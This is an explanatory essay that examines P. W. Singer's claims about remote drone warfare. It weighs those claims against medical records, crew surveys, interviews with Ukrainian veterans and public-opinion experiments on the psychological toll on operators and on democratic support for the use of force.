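# P. W. Singer on the psychology and politics of remote warfare

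## Singer's argument and the interviews behind it

P. W. Singer is an American political scientist who studies how the people and machines that fight wars are changing. When he published *Wired for War* in 2009, he was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He is now a strategist at New America, another think tank, and a professor of practice at Arizona State University, according to *Full Site Text*, the plain-text version of his website.

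The book covers all kinds of military robots, from the bomb-disposal machines that American troops used in Iraq to weapons that might one day choose their own targets. Part of it concerns remote warfare, in which people operate armed machines from far outside the fighting. Singer argued that remote warfare puts psychological strain on the people who conduct it and weakens voters' control over war in a democracy.

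Singer (2010), in *The Future of War*, traced his project partly to a conversation with a friend in the US Air Force who was fighting in the Iraq war but had never left the United States. He also recalled a Washington conference on what was revolutionary in modern warfare, where all the well-known experts spoke and none of them said the word "robot". So he set out to interview the people who built and used military robots, and to ask whether the machines made war more likely.

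### Going to war from Nevada

Singer's argument centres on the Predator, a propeller-driven drone 27 feet long, a bit smaller than a Cessna. It could stay up for 24 hours, and some Predators carried laser-guided Hellfire missiles. *Robots at War* (Singer, 2009), an excerpt from the book, describes how the Air Force flew the drone in what it called remote-split operations. The drone took off from a base in the war zone, while its pilot and its sensor operator, who aimed the camera and the laser, controlled it by satellite link from 7,500 miles away, mostly in converted trailers at two bases in Nevada.

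A Predator cost just under $4.5 million, so the price of one F-35 fighter would buy about thirty. Because a Predator carried no pilot, commanders could also send it low and slow over enemy ground, where they might well lose it. US forces had a handful of drones when they invaded Iraq in 2003 and more than 5,300 by the time Singer's book came out.

Singer uses the term "cubicle warrior" for someone who fights by remote control from a workstation far from the battlefield and goes home after the shift. In *Wired for War*, a February 2009 talk with the same title as his book, Singer (2009) compared this figure with his own grandfather, who served in the Pacific in the 1940s. For his grandfather, going to war meant going to a dangerous place, and his family did not know whether he would come back. A Predator pilot told Singer about spending a twelve-hour shift shooting at targets and directing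 kills, then driving twenty minutes home to eat dinner and talk with his children about their homework. Another pilot described seeing Americans killed "in front of your eyes" and then having to go to a PTA (parent-teacher association) meeting.

Singer concluded from this that while earlier inventions such as the machine gun changed how soldiers fought, robotics also changes who fights, and is ending humans' 5,000-year monopoly on war. That is an overstatement for the Predator, because two people still flew it and decided when to shoot. It did change the danger they faced and where they slept.

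### What the job does to the crew

Singer thought that remote crews did not have an easy war, even though nobody was shooting at them. He explained why most fully in Frontline's *P.W. Singer*, the transcript of a 2009 interview for an American public-television series.

Singer's argument starts with what drone crews see through their cameras. A bomber pilot in the Second World War saw little of what happened before or after he dropped his bombs. A Predator crew sees the target up close, the missile going in, and then the dead. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, Singer said operators can look at a target "for hours and hours and hours" before they fire. Elsewhere he praised this as a military asset, because a crew that circles a village for days learns its routines, much as a policeman learns his beat. But it also means that crews know those routines when they fire.

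Drone crews sometimes watch Americans die on screen. A staff sergeant told Singer about flying an unarmed drone while US soldiers died below it, and about the helplessness of only being able to watch. Singer also describes an Air Force sergeant who banged the table with her hand as she recounted such a scene, though this may be the same story.

When the shift ends, the Nevada crew member walks out into a country at peace, and does so again the next day, possibly for years. Deployed soldiers at least stay among other people who are at war, and they come home once, at the end of a tour. Singer believed that having no time to decompress made the crews' work harder. In Democracy Now!'s *Wired for War*, another interview from February 2009, he cited a commander who had found a drone squadron at home tougher to lead than a squadron deployed in the Middle East. The crews kept hours set by a war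 7,000 miles away. Singer added that many of them did not want to look soft by saying they were suffering more than the troops in the field, so they got less help than they needed. He told Frontline about a commander who kept having to remind his crews that lives depended on them. The commander fought to bring soldiers back from Iraq to visit the unit, and to get his pilots out to meet the people they knew only as lines of text.

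Soldiers have traditionally relied on a bond with the people beside them. Singer described an attack on an enemy mortar site outside Fallujah in which the drone teams never met and never spoke by radio or telephone. They ran the whole engagement in an internet chat room without knowing one another's names, a relationship he called "Facebook friendship". The example is weaker evidence than he wanted, because by his own account the teams performed "spectacularly", so they could evidently fight well as strangers. The idea that they had nobody to turn to afterwards is a sensible guess.

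This explains how strain could arise, but Singer also said that it had arisen. He said that some drone units showed more post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD, a psychiatric diagnosis for lasting symptoms such as intrusive memories after exposure to death or violence) than many units in Iraq. Medical records are needed to test that claim.

He also had a nearly opposite worry. One young pilot told him that killing enemy troops from afar was like a video game. *Warfare under the radar*, a profile of Singer by the journalist Christopher Shea (2016), quotes more of the remark: "It can get a little bloodthirsty, but it's ... cool." The military models many of its controllers on those of the PlayStation and the Xbox, partly because recruits already know how to use them. An executive at a robotics company wondered to Singer what would happen when people who had grown up playing *Grand Theft Auto*,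 a violent crime game, used the same controller to operate a real machine gun.

These worries conflict, and Singer never quite reconciles them. He explains why drone crews suffer by contrasting them with the bomber crews of the Second World War, who flew away and did not have to see the results. In the same Frontline interview, he uses those bomber crews as a precedent for why remote killing may come too easily. Men who would have balked at using a flamethrower face to face were able to burn German and Japanese cities from the air, and drone strikes, he says, add to the distance. A Predator crew can't be both closer to its victims than a bomber crew and further away, at least not in the same sense of "close".

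A drone crew in Nevada is perhaps both distant and close in different senses, since it is further in miles from its victims than any bomber crew ever was but sees them much more closely. Crews might also find it easy to fire and feel the strain later, on the drive home, or some people might feel the ease and others the strain. When Frontline asked Singer whether drone pilots were just gamers, he mostly answered that they take the work seriously. He said they see themselves as combatants and even wear their flight suits into the compound.

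First-hand accounts do not settle the matter, because there are so few of them. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, point out that security rules keep most crews quiet, and that writers have found support for both the traumatised hero and the callous joystick killer in the same few accounts. In the largest set of interviews they discuss, an Air Force colonel, Joseph Campo, spoke to 111 crew members in 13 squadrons. None of them thought the work comparable to a computer game, though serving airmen had reason to reject the comparison when talking to a colonel. A drone operator in a documentary film half accepted it, in a remark that reflects both of Singer's worries. He said the job was like playing one video game every day for four years, always on the same level.

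### What it does to a democracy

Singer's political argument begins with Immanuel Kant, who reasoned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it themselves will hesitate to start one, while a monarch who risks nothing will not. Kant wrote about republics, and later writers developed his idea into a theory of "democratic peace". Singer focused on the mechanism, reasoning that if democracies are careful about war because the public bears the burden, they should become less careful as that burden shrinks. He thought this had been happening in the United States for decades before any drone fired a missile.

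The United States no longer has a draft, war bonds or war taxes. More than 16 million Americans, about 11 per cent of the population, served in the Second World War, whereas most families now never have to ask whether a war will take one of their own. In *Interview with Peter W. Singer* (Bernard, Nikolova and Silverman, 2012), Singer told the Red Cross's journal that the public bought over $180 billion of bonds during the Second World War and none in the ten years of war before the interview, when the richest Americans got a tax cut.

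Singer wrote that the bars to war were already falling, and that with unmanned systems they "may well hit the ground". The remaining bar was the need to send soldiers. A president who sends machines instead can avoid having to persuade soldiers' families, and through them much of the country, that the cause is worth it.

R. D. Hooker, an Army colonel whom Singer quotes, believed that even people with no relative in uniform used to feel a war through the news of its dead. Drones change this too, because they record video of the fighting. By mid-2007 YouTube held more than 7,000 clips of combat in Iraq, many of them from drones and other unmanned sensors. Soldiers called such footage "war porn". Somebody emailed Singer a clip of a Predator strike under the heading "Watch this"; it showed bodies flying through the air, set to a pop song called "I Just Want to Fly". Singer expected that people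 would "watch more but experience less", though the footage could in principle bring a war closer to home. The clips are like basketball highlights, which leave out the training, strategy and context, and American websites usually ban the ones in which Americans die.

A public in this state does little to check its leaders' optimism. Few governments start a war they expect to lose, so overconfidence matters a good deal, and Singer had several reasons to think robots would increase it. People believe robots favour the attacker. The technology improves so quickly that a government with a lead may want to use it before rivals catch up. Contractors exaggerate what their robots can do to sell them, and some leaders believe the claims. James Der Derian, then an expert on new modes of war at Brown University, told Singer that leaders who expected little harm on either side would reach for such weapons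 early "rather than spending weeks and months slogging at diplomacy". A former general added that a war that puts little burden on the public is also easier to continue, because people don't get upset enough to force a change of course.

Lawrence Korb, a former Navy flight officer who served as an assistant secretary of defence under Ronald Reagan, made the best-known forecast in this part of the book. Korb liked unmanned systems because they save lives. But he told Singer in 2007 that people would support force more readily if they thought it required no sacrifice, and that politicians would do more "marketing of wars". He expected "more Kosovos and less Iraqs". By Kosovos he meant punishment from the air, as in NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which used no ground troops. He expected invasions to become rarer because anything that put soldiers in danger would need a stronger justification.

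Singer did not find this reassuring. Remote strikes, like those the United States launched against al-Qaeda in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998, had drawn the country into problems without solving them. He also suspected that Korb was wrong about wars like Iraq. The lure of an easy, early victory had helped take the United States into Iraq, and if robots renewed that lure, there might be more wars like it too.

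That reply makes the argument more alarming and much harder to test. Korb predicted more air strikes and fewer invasions. Singer allows that invasions may increase too, so his argument would fit a decade with many invasions or a decade with few. The testable part is the claim both men share, that leaders will resort to force sooner.

Kosovo is also an awkward example because leaders discovered nearly riskless war there before they had armed drones. NATO fought largely with crewed aircraft, and American bombers flew above the reach of anti-aircraft weapons. Michael O'Hanlon, a colleague of Singer's at Brookings, made this point to Shea. He thought the 1990s were in many ways the more troublesome decade for the dream of riskless war, and noted that the United States had sent large numbers of troops to fight face to face in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shea also spoke to Peter Feaver, a political scientist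 who had served in the White House under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush and who remembered officials as sometimes overconfident but always wary. Feaver's account does little to weaken Singer's argument, since Singer alleged overconfidence. O'Hanlon's objection is more serious because it means that anyone who blames drones has to show what they add to cruise missiles and high-flying bombers. Micah Zenko, who has studied small uses of force since 1982, gave Shea one answer. He said that crewed jets over Pakistan would have needed escorts and rescue teams, and that fears for pilots had often tipped debates against striking.

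Singer objected to such interventions even if drones could, as enthusiasts claim, stop a massacre without any sacrifice by the country that sends them. He wrote that voters who sacrifice nothing will weigh a war as they weigh a rise in bridge tolls, and that a democracy that decides about killing in that spirit has lost something even if the war goes well. He also thought that a nation that helps only when it has to sacrifice almost nothing shows very little commitment to the people it helps, and he called this "somewhat selfish charity". He told his audience in 2009 that taking the humans out of a humanitarian intervention shows that you care but also "that you don't care enough".

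Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave Shea the opposing argument. A country might stay out of a just intervention that would work because it could lose too many pilots. If drones get that country to act, they may be a moral gain. The people it rescues probably wouldn't care much about its motives. Singer partly concedes this when he writes that the lack of risk does not mean the nation shouldn't act. His objection is about the character of the country that intervenes, and it gives little help in deciding whether to intervene. He also did not oppose drones as such, and told Bernard and colleagues that he agreed with the goal of many of the operations that troubled him.

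### What the interviews can carry

Singer talked to roboticists, 19-year-old drone pilots, four-star generals, officials, human rights activists, Red Cross lawyers, Iraqi insurgents, and journalists in countries where drones fly. In the *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), on the blog of the Washington think tank CNAS, he said he had deliberately written a pop-culture book with lots of anecdotes because his field too often makes war dull.

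Interviews are good for finding mechanisms that nobody had thought to look for, and some of Singer's did this. A senior official in the Bush administration told him that unmanned war played to American strengths, because technology was what scared people. A newspaper editor in Lebanon, with a drone overhead as he spoke, told him that the machines showed the Americans and Israelis to be cowards, and that killing a few of their soldiers would be enough to defeat them. A questionnaire for American officers would not have revealed the editor's view, or the helplessness of flying an unarmed drone over a losing fight.

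The interviews are also limited by Singer's choice of people. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2009), called it "largely an insider's critique". He thought that Singer had spoken to too few critics outside the military and the robotics business, and that it showed. Singer admired the way a drone could watch the back of a house for an escaping "bad guy" while troops entered the front. Gusterson asked how an operator thousands of miles away would know whether the person running was a "bad guy" or simply terrified of the troops.

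Singer's strongest evidence was the agreement among his interviewees. In his February 2009 talk, he said that almost everyone he interviewed had raised the fear that robots would make war more likely, including a special operations officer who was putting people in Guantánamo and an activist who was trying to close it. In *War as Entertainment?*, a short statement from later that month, Singer (2009) changed this to a concern that *all* of them shared. The agreement is striking either way, but it shows only how widespread the fear was. These people had watched the same invasion of Iraq go wrong, and none of them had seen what presidents would have done in the same disputes without drones.

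The stories also changed a little as Singer retold them. In one interview, a wife is angry at her husband about a PTA meeting twenty minutes after a strike, and in another she is angry about soccer practice. Such changes are harmless, and most people who give a lot of talks make them, but they suggest treating the anecdotes as illustrations rather than records. Even an accurate anecdote could not show how common the strain is. Measuring that requires knowing how many crew members there were, how many fell ill, and how many would have fallen ill in some other military job.

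So three of Singer's claims need another kind of evidence. He says that remote crews suffer heavy strain, at least as heavy as that of troops in the war zone. Researchers can check this by comparing crews' medical records and survey answers with those of a comparison group. He also says that once machines take the risks, the public comes to see war as demanding little sacrifice and so supports it more readily. To test this, researchers can describe the same crisis to randomly chosen people, with and without danger to their own troops, and compare the answers. Finally, he says that leaders who have drones resort to force sooner, in disputes they would otherwise have left alone or left to diplomats. Evidence on this would come from the record of what governments decided.

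## Drone crews' mental health: records, surveys and interviews

Singer made his boldest claim about drone crews in a February 2009 TED talk, when he said drone pilots had "higher rates of PTSD" than many of the units actually in Iraq (reprinted in Media Roots, 2011). He told Frontline much the same, but only about some drone units. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, probably in autumn 2009, he said only that combat stress in some remote units was "as high as for some of the units physically deployed". This claim is much weaker because it concerns stress in general rather than a diagnosis, and puts the remote units level with some deployed units rather than above many of them.

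By February 2013 Singer had dropped the comparison. Commenting on a new Pentagon study, he told The New York Times that drone work "still involves tough stressors and has tough consequences for those crews". Reason's *Military Frets Over Drone Pilot PTSD* reprinted the remarks. In 2015 he told NPR that drone operators, and the analysts who watch the video, still suffer from "PTSD or burnout or the like", but he didn't say whether they suffer more than anyone else.

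### Where the claim came from

Singer named no study in any of these remarks, and there may not have been one. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou traced the story of the traumatised drone pilot to an Associated Press report of August 2008, according to the blog post Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the Drone 9* (2013). The reporter, Scott Lindlaw, wrote that Predator crews were suffering "some of the same psychological stresses as their comrades on the battlefield", but that statement doesn't show how common the stresses were. Another blog post, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Drone Warfare and Social Distance* (2011), gave three reasons why drone pilots might have more PTSD than airmen in the field, all of them close to Singer's own. Its writer could not easily find evidence that they did, and asked readers for help.

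There was hardly any research on drone crews' mental health. *Stress Among UAV Operators* (2014) reports that a search of a psychology database found only one published experiment on stress in drone pilots. In March 2013, the epidemiologist Jean Otto and the Air Force doctor Bryant Webber published what they described as the first report to document how often mental health problems occurred among the Air Force's drone pilots. If they were right, Singer had no published diagnosis rates to use in 2009. He might have heard unpublished figures from a commander, or people might have changed a story about similar stresses into one about higher rates as they repeated it.

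### Pilots' medical records

Otto and Webber compared 12 mental health outcomes among all 709 drone pilots and all 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the Air Force from 2003 to 2011 (Psychiatric News, *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft*, 2013). In the raw records, the drone pilots' rate of mental health problems was 60 per cent higher, according to *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots*, an article on the drone-industry site UAS Vision. But the two groups also differed in age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems. After adjusting for these factors, Otto and Webber found no significant difference in PTSD, depression or anxiety.

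Journalists reported this as both good and bad news. Psychiatric News took it to mean that flying a drone is much like flying anything else, while the article in Reason took it as further evidence that remote work is hazardous. *Stress Among UAV Operators* paraphrases The New York Times as reporting that drone pilots had PTSD rates similar to those of more traditional combatants. Those combatants were other pilots, though, and pilots are an unusually healthy group. WORLD's *Far from battle, drone pilots still feel stress of war* notes that both kinds of pilot had fewer problems than the rest of the Air Force. Drone pilots could be as healthy as fighter pilots and still be much healthier than infantrymen in Iraq, whom the study did not include.

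Military researchers later extended the comparison to June 2019 and added the "RPA crew", the members of a drone team who are not pilots, such as the sensor operator. (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force's term for a drone with a human crew.) For each group they calculated an adjusted incidence rate ratio. This is the group's rate of new diagnoses divided by the rate among the 840,812 people in all other Air Force jobs, after allowing for age, sex, race or ethnicity, and number of deployments. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

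| Group | Mental and behavioural diagnoses | Fatigue | Sleep disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone pilots (2,687) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.32 |
| Pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed (13,384) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| RPA crew (6,793) | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Drone pilots received mental and behavioural diagnoses at 0.44 times the rate of the Air Force at large. For pilots who had flown crewed aircraft and deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, the figure was 0.31. Drone pilots' rate was therefore about 40 per cent higher than that of these other pilots (the author's own calculation, 0.44 divided by 0.31). It would be accurate to report either that drone pilots have 56 per cent fewer of these diagnoses than their colleagues or that they have about 40 per cent more, depending on the comparison group.

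Some of that 40 per cent may come from how the researchers classified people. They counted anyone who had ever been an Air Force drone pilot as one for their whole career, so the drone pilots' figures could include diagnoses from years in another job. They acknowledged that this probably inflated those figures. Unlike Otto and Webber, they also did not adjust for earlier mental health problems.

The RPA crew had about as many mental and behavioural diagnoses as everyone else, but they had about a third more PTSD diagnoses than people in other Air Force jobs (a ratio of 1.32). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 1.52, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the best support for Singer in the medical records, but it doesn't test his comparison with being in Iraq. The study compared the crew with airmen who had deployed about as often, and few in either group had deployed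 much. It suggests that working on a drone team is worse for you than an ordinary Air Force job, which is more plausible than the claim that it is worse than being in Iraq.

### Healthy pilots and silent ones

Drone pilots had lower recorded rates of PTSD than the Air Force as a whole, while the rest of the crew had higher rates. The video they watch can hardly explain this difference, because a drone's pilot and sensor operator work side by side and see much the same footage.

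Selection is probably part of the explanation. The Air Force sets stricter mental and physical standards for pilots than for most other jobs, so people at higher risk of illness are less likely to become pilots. Researchers call this the "healthy flyer effect".

Pilots also have a strong reason not to report mental health symptoms. A pilot diagnosed with a mental disorder loses flying status until treatment has worked and the Air Force grants a waiver, which often takes three months to a year. In a 2013 interview described by WORLD, Otto conceded that pilots of both kinds may hide symptoms from doctors for fear of being grounded, and that her study might have underestimated their problems. The sleep figures are consistent with underreporting. Both kinds of pilot had more sleep disorders on record than the rest of the Air Force, perhaps because it is easier to tell a doctor that you sleep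 badly than that you are depressed. Night shifts and deployments may also have disrupted their sleep.

Pilots look healthier in medical records partly because selection favors healthy people and partly because some pilots don't report symptoms, and the records can't be used to separate these effects. Comparing drone pilots with other pilots partly avoids this problem, since the Air Force screens both groups and can ground both. The 1.4 is therefore a better guide than the 0.44 to how flying drones affects pilots, despite doubts about how the researchers sorted people.

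### Soldiers who fly drones

Army data allow a comparison closer to the one Singer had in mind, because the Army's other soldiers include the infantry. In *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022), Nelson, Wilson and Kurina followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, of whom 2,856 operated drones. About 3.3 per cent of the drone operators received a PTSD diagnosis, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. The operators' hazard of a diagnosis (roughly, the chance of getting one at any given moment) was 34 per cent lower after adjusting for age, sex, race, marital status, religion, aptitude scores, length of service and time since combat, among other things.

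Nelson and colleagues also adjusted for soldiers' scores on a PTSD symptom questionnaire. This is a strange choice, because if the work gave operators symptoms, the adjustment would remove some of the work's effect from the result. But this can't explain the whole gap, since the operators had fewer than half as many diagnoses before any adjustment.

Under-reporting is harder to rule out. Drone operators were 35 per cent less likely than other soldiers to take the questionnaire, and those who took it had about the same adjusted scores as everyone else. Operators may have had fewer symptoms and so less reason to take it. Nelson and colleagues thought operators might also be playing down their symptoms to keep working, or that repeated exposure through a screen might dull the emotional effect, which is close to Singer's worry about video games. The study followed most soldiers for only about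 two years, and some people develop PTSD later.

These operators also differed from Singer's cubicle warriors. Army drones mostly fly lower and over shorter distances than the Air Force's, and the Army may assign their operators directly to a fighting unit. More than half of those in the study had been on a combat deployment, and they might know the soldiers they saw wounded on the screen. So the study counts against the idea that watching war through a camera is worse than fighting on the ground, but it can't show how driving home to Las Vegas afterwards affects people.

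### What crews report anonymously

If fear of grounding keeps pilots away from doctors, an anonymous survey should catch some of what the records miss. In *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) report on a 2012 web survey of Air Force drone operators. About half of those invited, 1,094 people, completed it. They filled in a 45-item questionnaire on distress, which covers topics such as relationship problems and quality of life, and a 17-item checklist of PTSD symptoms. About 10.7 per cent were highly distressed, but only 1.57 per cent, or 17 people, had a high score for PTSD symptoms.

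An earlier survey by some of the same researchers is probably the closest test of Singer's claim, because they carried it out in 2010, a year after he made the claim. About 5 per cent of 670 drone operators had high PTSD scores, compared with 2 per cent of airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base. The researchers compared the operators' rate with an estimate of 12 to 17 per cent for soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

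That doesn't quite refute Singer, who spoke of "many" units and not of the average soldier. Published estimates of combat-related PTSD range from 4 to 17 per cent, depending on the people surveyed and the measure used, so 5 per cent falls near the lower end. Nelson and colleagues also cite a later Air Force survey in which 6.2 per cent of drone operators met the symptom criteria for PTSD. This is four times the 2012 figure, though part of the difference may come from how PTSD was measured, since the 2012 survey counted only people with a high total score. Singer's statement to WNYC that crews' stress was as high as in some deployed units could well be true, but the surveys give little support to what he told TED.

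The surveys also missed many operators, about six in ten in 2010 and about half in 2012. Those who did not take part might have been the most exhausted, or they might have had nothing to complain about. The share of respondents with high distress fell from about 20 per cent in 2010 to 11 per cent in 2012, after the Air Force had sent psychologists with top-secret clearances to some units and several units had made their shifts more predictable. But in 2010 the researchers had handed out paper forms in person, and Chappelle and colleagues warn against reading too much into the fall.

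Both surveys asked crews what caused them the most stress. In 2012 crews named staff shortages, long hours, extra paperwork and rotating between day, evening and night shifts. They also described six-day weeks and cancelled leave. Crew members were about twice as likely to be highly distressed if they worked more than 50 hours a week, worked evenings or nights, or had spent over two years in the job. None of the operators listed combat as a top source of stress.

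This fits poorly with Singer's emphasis on what crews see. It may also partly reflect the wording of the question, since people asked about "occupational stressors" will tend to think of rosters and managers. Someone might find a strike harder to bear than a night shift but complain more about the night shift because it comes round every month. Longer hours also mean more time watching people die. Operators who worked over 50 hours a week were about four times as likely to have a high PTSD score, but that figure is very rough because there were only 17 high scorers.

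One part of Singer's account does appear in the crews' answers. In 2010, they listed among their top stressors the daily effort of combining war with family life and household chores, which the Air Force calls being "deployed in garrison". By 2012, paperwork had replaced it on the list.

### Moral injury

Even if crews reported their symptoms honestly, some of their suffering would not count as PTSD. One example is moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A drone operator who follows a man for a week, kills him and later decides the killing was wrong may feel guilt and shame for years without the flashbacks and avoidance that a doctor looks for in PTSD. Chappelle and colleagues used a definition of PTSD that required intense fear, helplessness or horror at the time of the event, and this operator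 might have felt none of them. A doctor might record depression or a family problem instead, or the operator might never see a doctor.

There are reasons to expect moral injury among drone crews. Chappelle and colleagues note that operators can become attached to the people they track, and feel grief or remorse when a mission kills civilians or friendly troops. They also cite a study of more than 2,700 American soldiers that linked killing, and feeling responsible for killing, with PTSD symptoms and other emotional problems. Some researchers think that killing from a safe place and then going home makes moral injury worse, which is close to Singer's view. But neither the records nor the surveys measured moral injury, so they don't show how common it is.

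The US defence policy bill for fiscal 2026 called for a psychological study of drone operators and analysts, according to a December 2025 DefenseScoop article cited in *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026). The study will be most useful if it covers guilt as well as PTSD, compares crews with troops who deployed, and follows people after they leave the service, when a diagnosis can no longer ground them.

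### Drone operators at the front

Skorokhod and colleagues interviewed 39 Ukrainian veterans for Veteran Hub, an organisation that supports former soldiers, between March and June 2026. All had flown drones on or near the front line, and 32 had carried out strikes. Their experience differed from that of the pilot Singer describes, who kills by day and eats dinner with his children. Many spent days or weeks at their positions, and one crew stayed for nine months with almost no relief. Russian forces treat drone operators as priority targets because killing them blinds the units they support. Some operators had to cross open ground, possibly mined or under fire, to recover a drone that volunteers had paid for.

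These veterans therefore worked through a screen but had no commute, which helps to separate two things that Singer treated together. Most said the screen didn't make the fighting feel less real, though the researchers had expected it to, perhaps by making it feel like a computer game. Several said this was because they shared a radio channel with the infantry and could hear men screaming. One said he felt inside the picture. A few did think of the fighting as a game or as unreal, which the researchers interpret as a defence against what these veterans were seeing. That offers one way to reconcile Singer's two worries, because a man who talks about a strike as if it were a game may be doing so to cope with it.

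Operators often found being unable to act the hardest part. On reconnaissance flights, they watched their own infantry come under fire but had no weapon to help them. One veteran said that guiding assault groups was the worst, because he lived alongside the men and their lives depended on what he noticed. Another had flown low over bodies to work out which of his friends they were. The staff sergeant with the unarmed drone had described the same helplessness to Singer. If it troubles operators in Ukrainian dugouts as well as in Nevada, the drive home after a shift can't be the only cause of their distress.

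Many crew members felt joy or relief after a successful strike, because a dead enemy could no longer kill their comrades, and for some, killing became routine. Others found it hard. One veteran kept thinking, with every enemy he killed, that the same could happen to his own side. Crews also had to decide whether to strike near civilians. One veteran described a building with Russian soldiers inside and civilians sheltering in the basement. His unit could have dropped a munition on it from a drone but chose not to. Another said that such strikes sometimes went ahead, because a brigade's job is to protect its infantry.

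The study doesn't show how common any of this is. The researchers had no comparison group, and everyone they spoke to had volunteered to fight, mostly to defend their own country from invasion. An American who fires on a stranger in Afghanistan might find it much harder to feel that the killing was necessary. The researchers also avoided detailed questions about losses and traumatic events, to spare the veterans. This may partly explain why many of them described their strikes calmly.

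## Experiments on distance, public support and escalation

The people who fly drones differ from other soldiers in many ways besides the job, and researchers can adjust for only some of them. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment. Researchers describe a planned attack to a large number of people, telling each person at random that either drones or soldiers will carry it out. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if one group clearly supports the attack more, the choice of weapon is probably the reason. Interviews and historical evidence can't isolate the weapon's effect in this way. The drawback of experiments is that participants respond to a hypothetical attack rather than a real war.

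### Killing from another room

Singer worried that remote control makes killing too easy. Royakkers and van Est (2010), in *The cubicle warrior*, developed this worry into an argument about who is responsible when a remote-controlled weapon kills civilians. They argued that the system of screens and controls conditions operators to dehumanise the enemy, and so to disengage morally from killing. It would then be hard to hold the operator who fires fully responsible.

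The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested part of this idea with ladybugs. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they had people operate a machine that seemed to kill the insects but did not harm them. People in the same room as the ladybugs tried to kill fewer of them than people who operated the machine remotely. Some of the remote group believed the machine was in another room and others believed it was in another state, but the extra distance made no significant difference. Rutchick's team concluded that feeling remote matters more than physical distance.

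If that is right, the miles between Nevada and the war zone matter less than how remote the target feels, and drone crews see their targets in detail. So the experiment supports the idea that remoteness makes killing easier, but it doesn't show that drone crews feel remote from their targets.

Killing ladybugs is also very different from killing people. Drone crews kill after long training and usually on orders. That training may already have overcome any reluctance like that felt by participants in the same room as the insects, in which case distance would do little to make crews more willing to kill.

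Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021) describes a study of personal diaries by 43 US Air Force drone personnel, which revealed strong moral emotions in a macho culture where people rarely talk about their feelings. People who keep diaries may be more reflective than their colleagues, but the diaries and the distress that some crews report are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who fight through a screen feel no moral concern. They do fit the weaker idea that crews find it easy to fire and feel the strain later.

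### Drones, piloted aircraft and ground troops

Singer's claim about the public is easier to test, because researchers can recruit the people it concerns, but opinion polls alone can't settle it. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, cite two polls from the summer of 2014, when Americans were debating strikes on the Islamic State. In one, people favoured drone strikes considerably more than strikes by piloted aircraft, as Singer would expect. In the other, the most popular choice was to use both, although that would put pilots in danger. Perhaps people thought a combination would work better, but the polls weren't designed to find out why.

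Walsh and Schulzke, both political scientists, therefore ran an experiment in January 2015. They recruited 3,784 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. In each story, the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to fight terrorists, stop mass killing, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or save a foreign government from its internal enemies.

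People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks, whatever the purpose. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for stopping mass killing, where they preferred piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke couldn't explain this exception. It slightly weakens Strawser's case that drones might lead countries to carry out rescues they would otherwise avoid, though even there people preferred drones to ground troops.

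Support differed little among the three kinds of attack. The average stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove" for all of them, and switching from ground troops to drones made about as much difference as the respondent's gender. Walsh and Schulzke judged Singer's prediction about democratic accountability "probably too strong".

Mechanical Turk users tend to be younger and better educated than other Americans, and are more likely to be Democrats. For their next book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke had the polling firm YouGov recruit 1,000 adults representative of the US population. Each person imagined being secretary of defence and made five choices, each between two proposed attacks. The attacks varied at random in six respects, including the weapon, the purpose and the risk to civilians, so the effects of these factors could be compared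 on one scale.

| Change to the proposed attack | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Ground troops instead of drones | −7.3 percentage points |
| Piloted aircraft instead of drones | −1.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| High instead of low risk of civilian casualties | −15.9 points |
| High instead of low chance of success | +18.3 points |
| Restraining a foreign state instead of fighting terrorism | −10.9 points |

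Replacing ground troops with drones raised support, but replacing piloted aircraft made hardly any difference. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred drones to ground troops.

A second experiment, about an attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen, had similar results. In another YouGov sample, the odds of someone giving the attack a higher rating were 28 per cent lower with ground troops than with drones, after adjusting for factors such as party and age. Without those adjustments, the gap was 21 per cent and only marginally significant, but it was larger and clearer in a repeat with 1,202 Mechanical Turk users. Drones had no significant advantage over piloted aircraft in either sample.

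This supports O'Hanlon's objection that leaders had nearly riskless war before they had armed drones. Walsh and Schulzke think decades of American air superiority have made all air war look fairly safe to the public. But after choosing between attacks, the YouGov respondents rated piloted aircraft as markedly more dangerous to American personnel than drones. This did not much reduce their support for piloted strikes. Perhaps the thought of troops fighting on the ground matters to people, while a small risk to two pilots hardly does.

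These results don't show that drones lead people to choose force over peace, because respondents had to pick one of two attacks each time, even if they would rather have had neither. Walsh and Schulzke recognised this problem and ran another experiment to see whether drones would win support for attacks that had little chance of success or when there was a good alternative to fighting. People still hesitated when drones were available. This is the most direct test of whether the public would let a president use drones instead of diplomacy, and the result counts against Singer.

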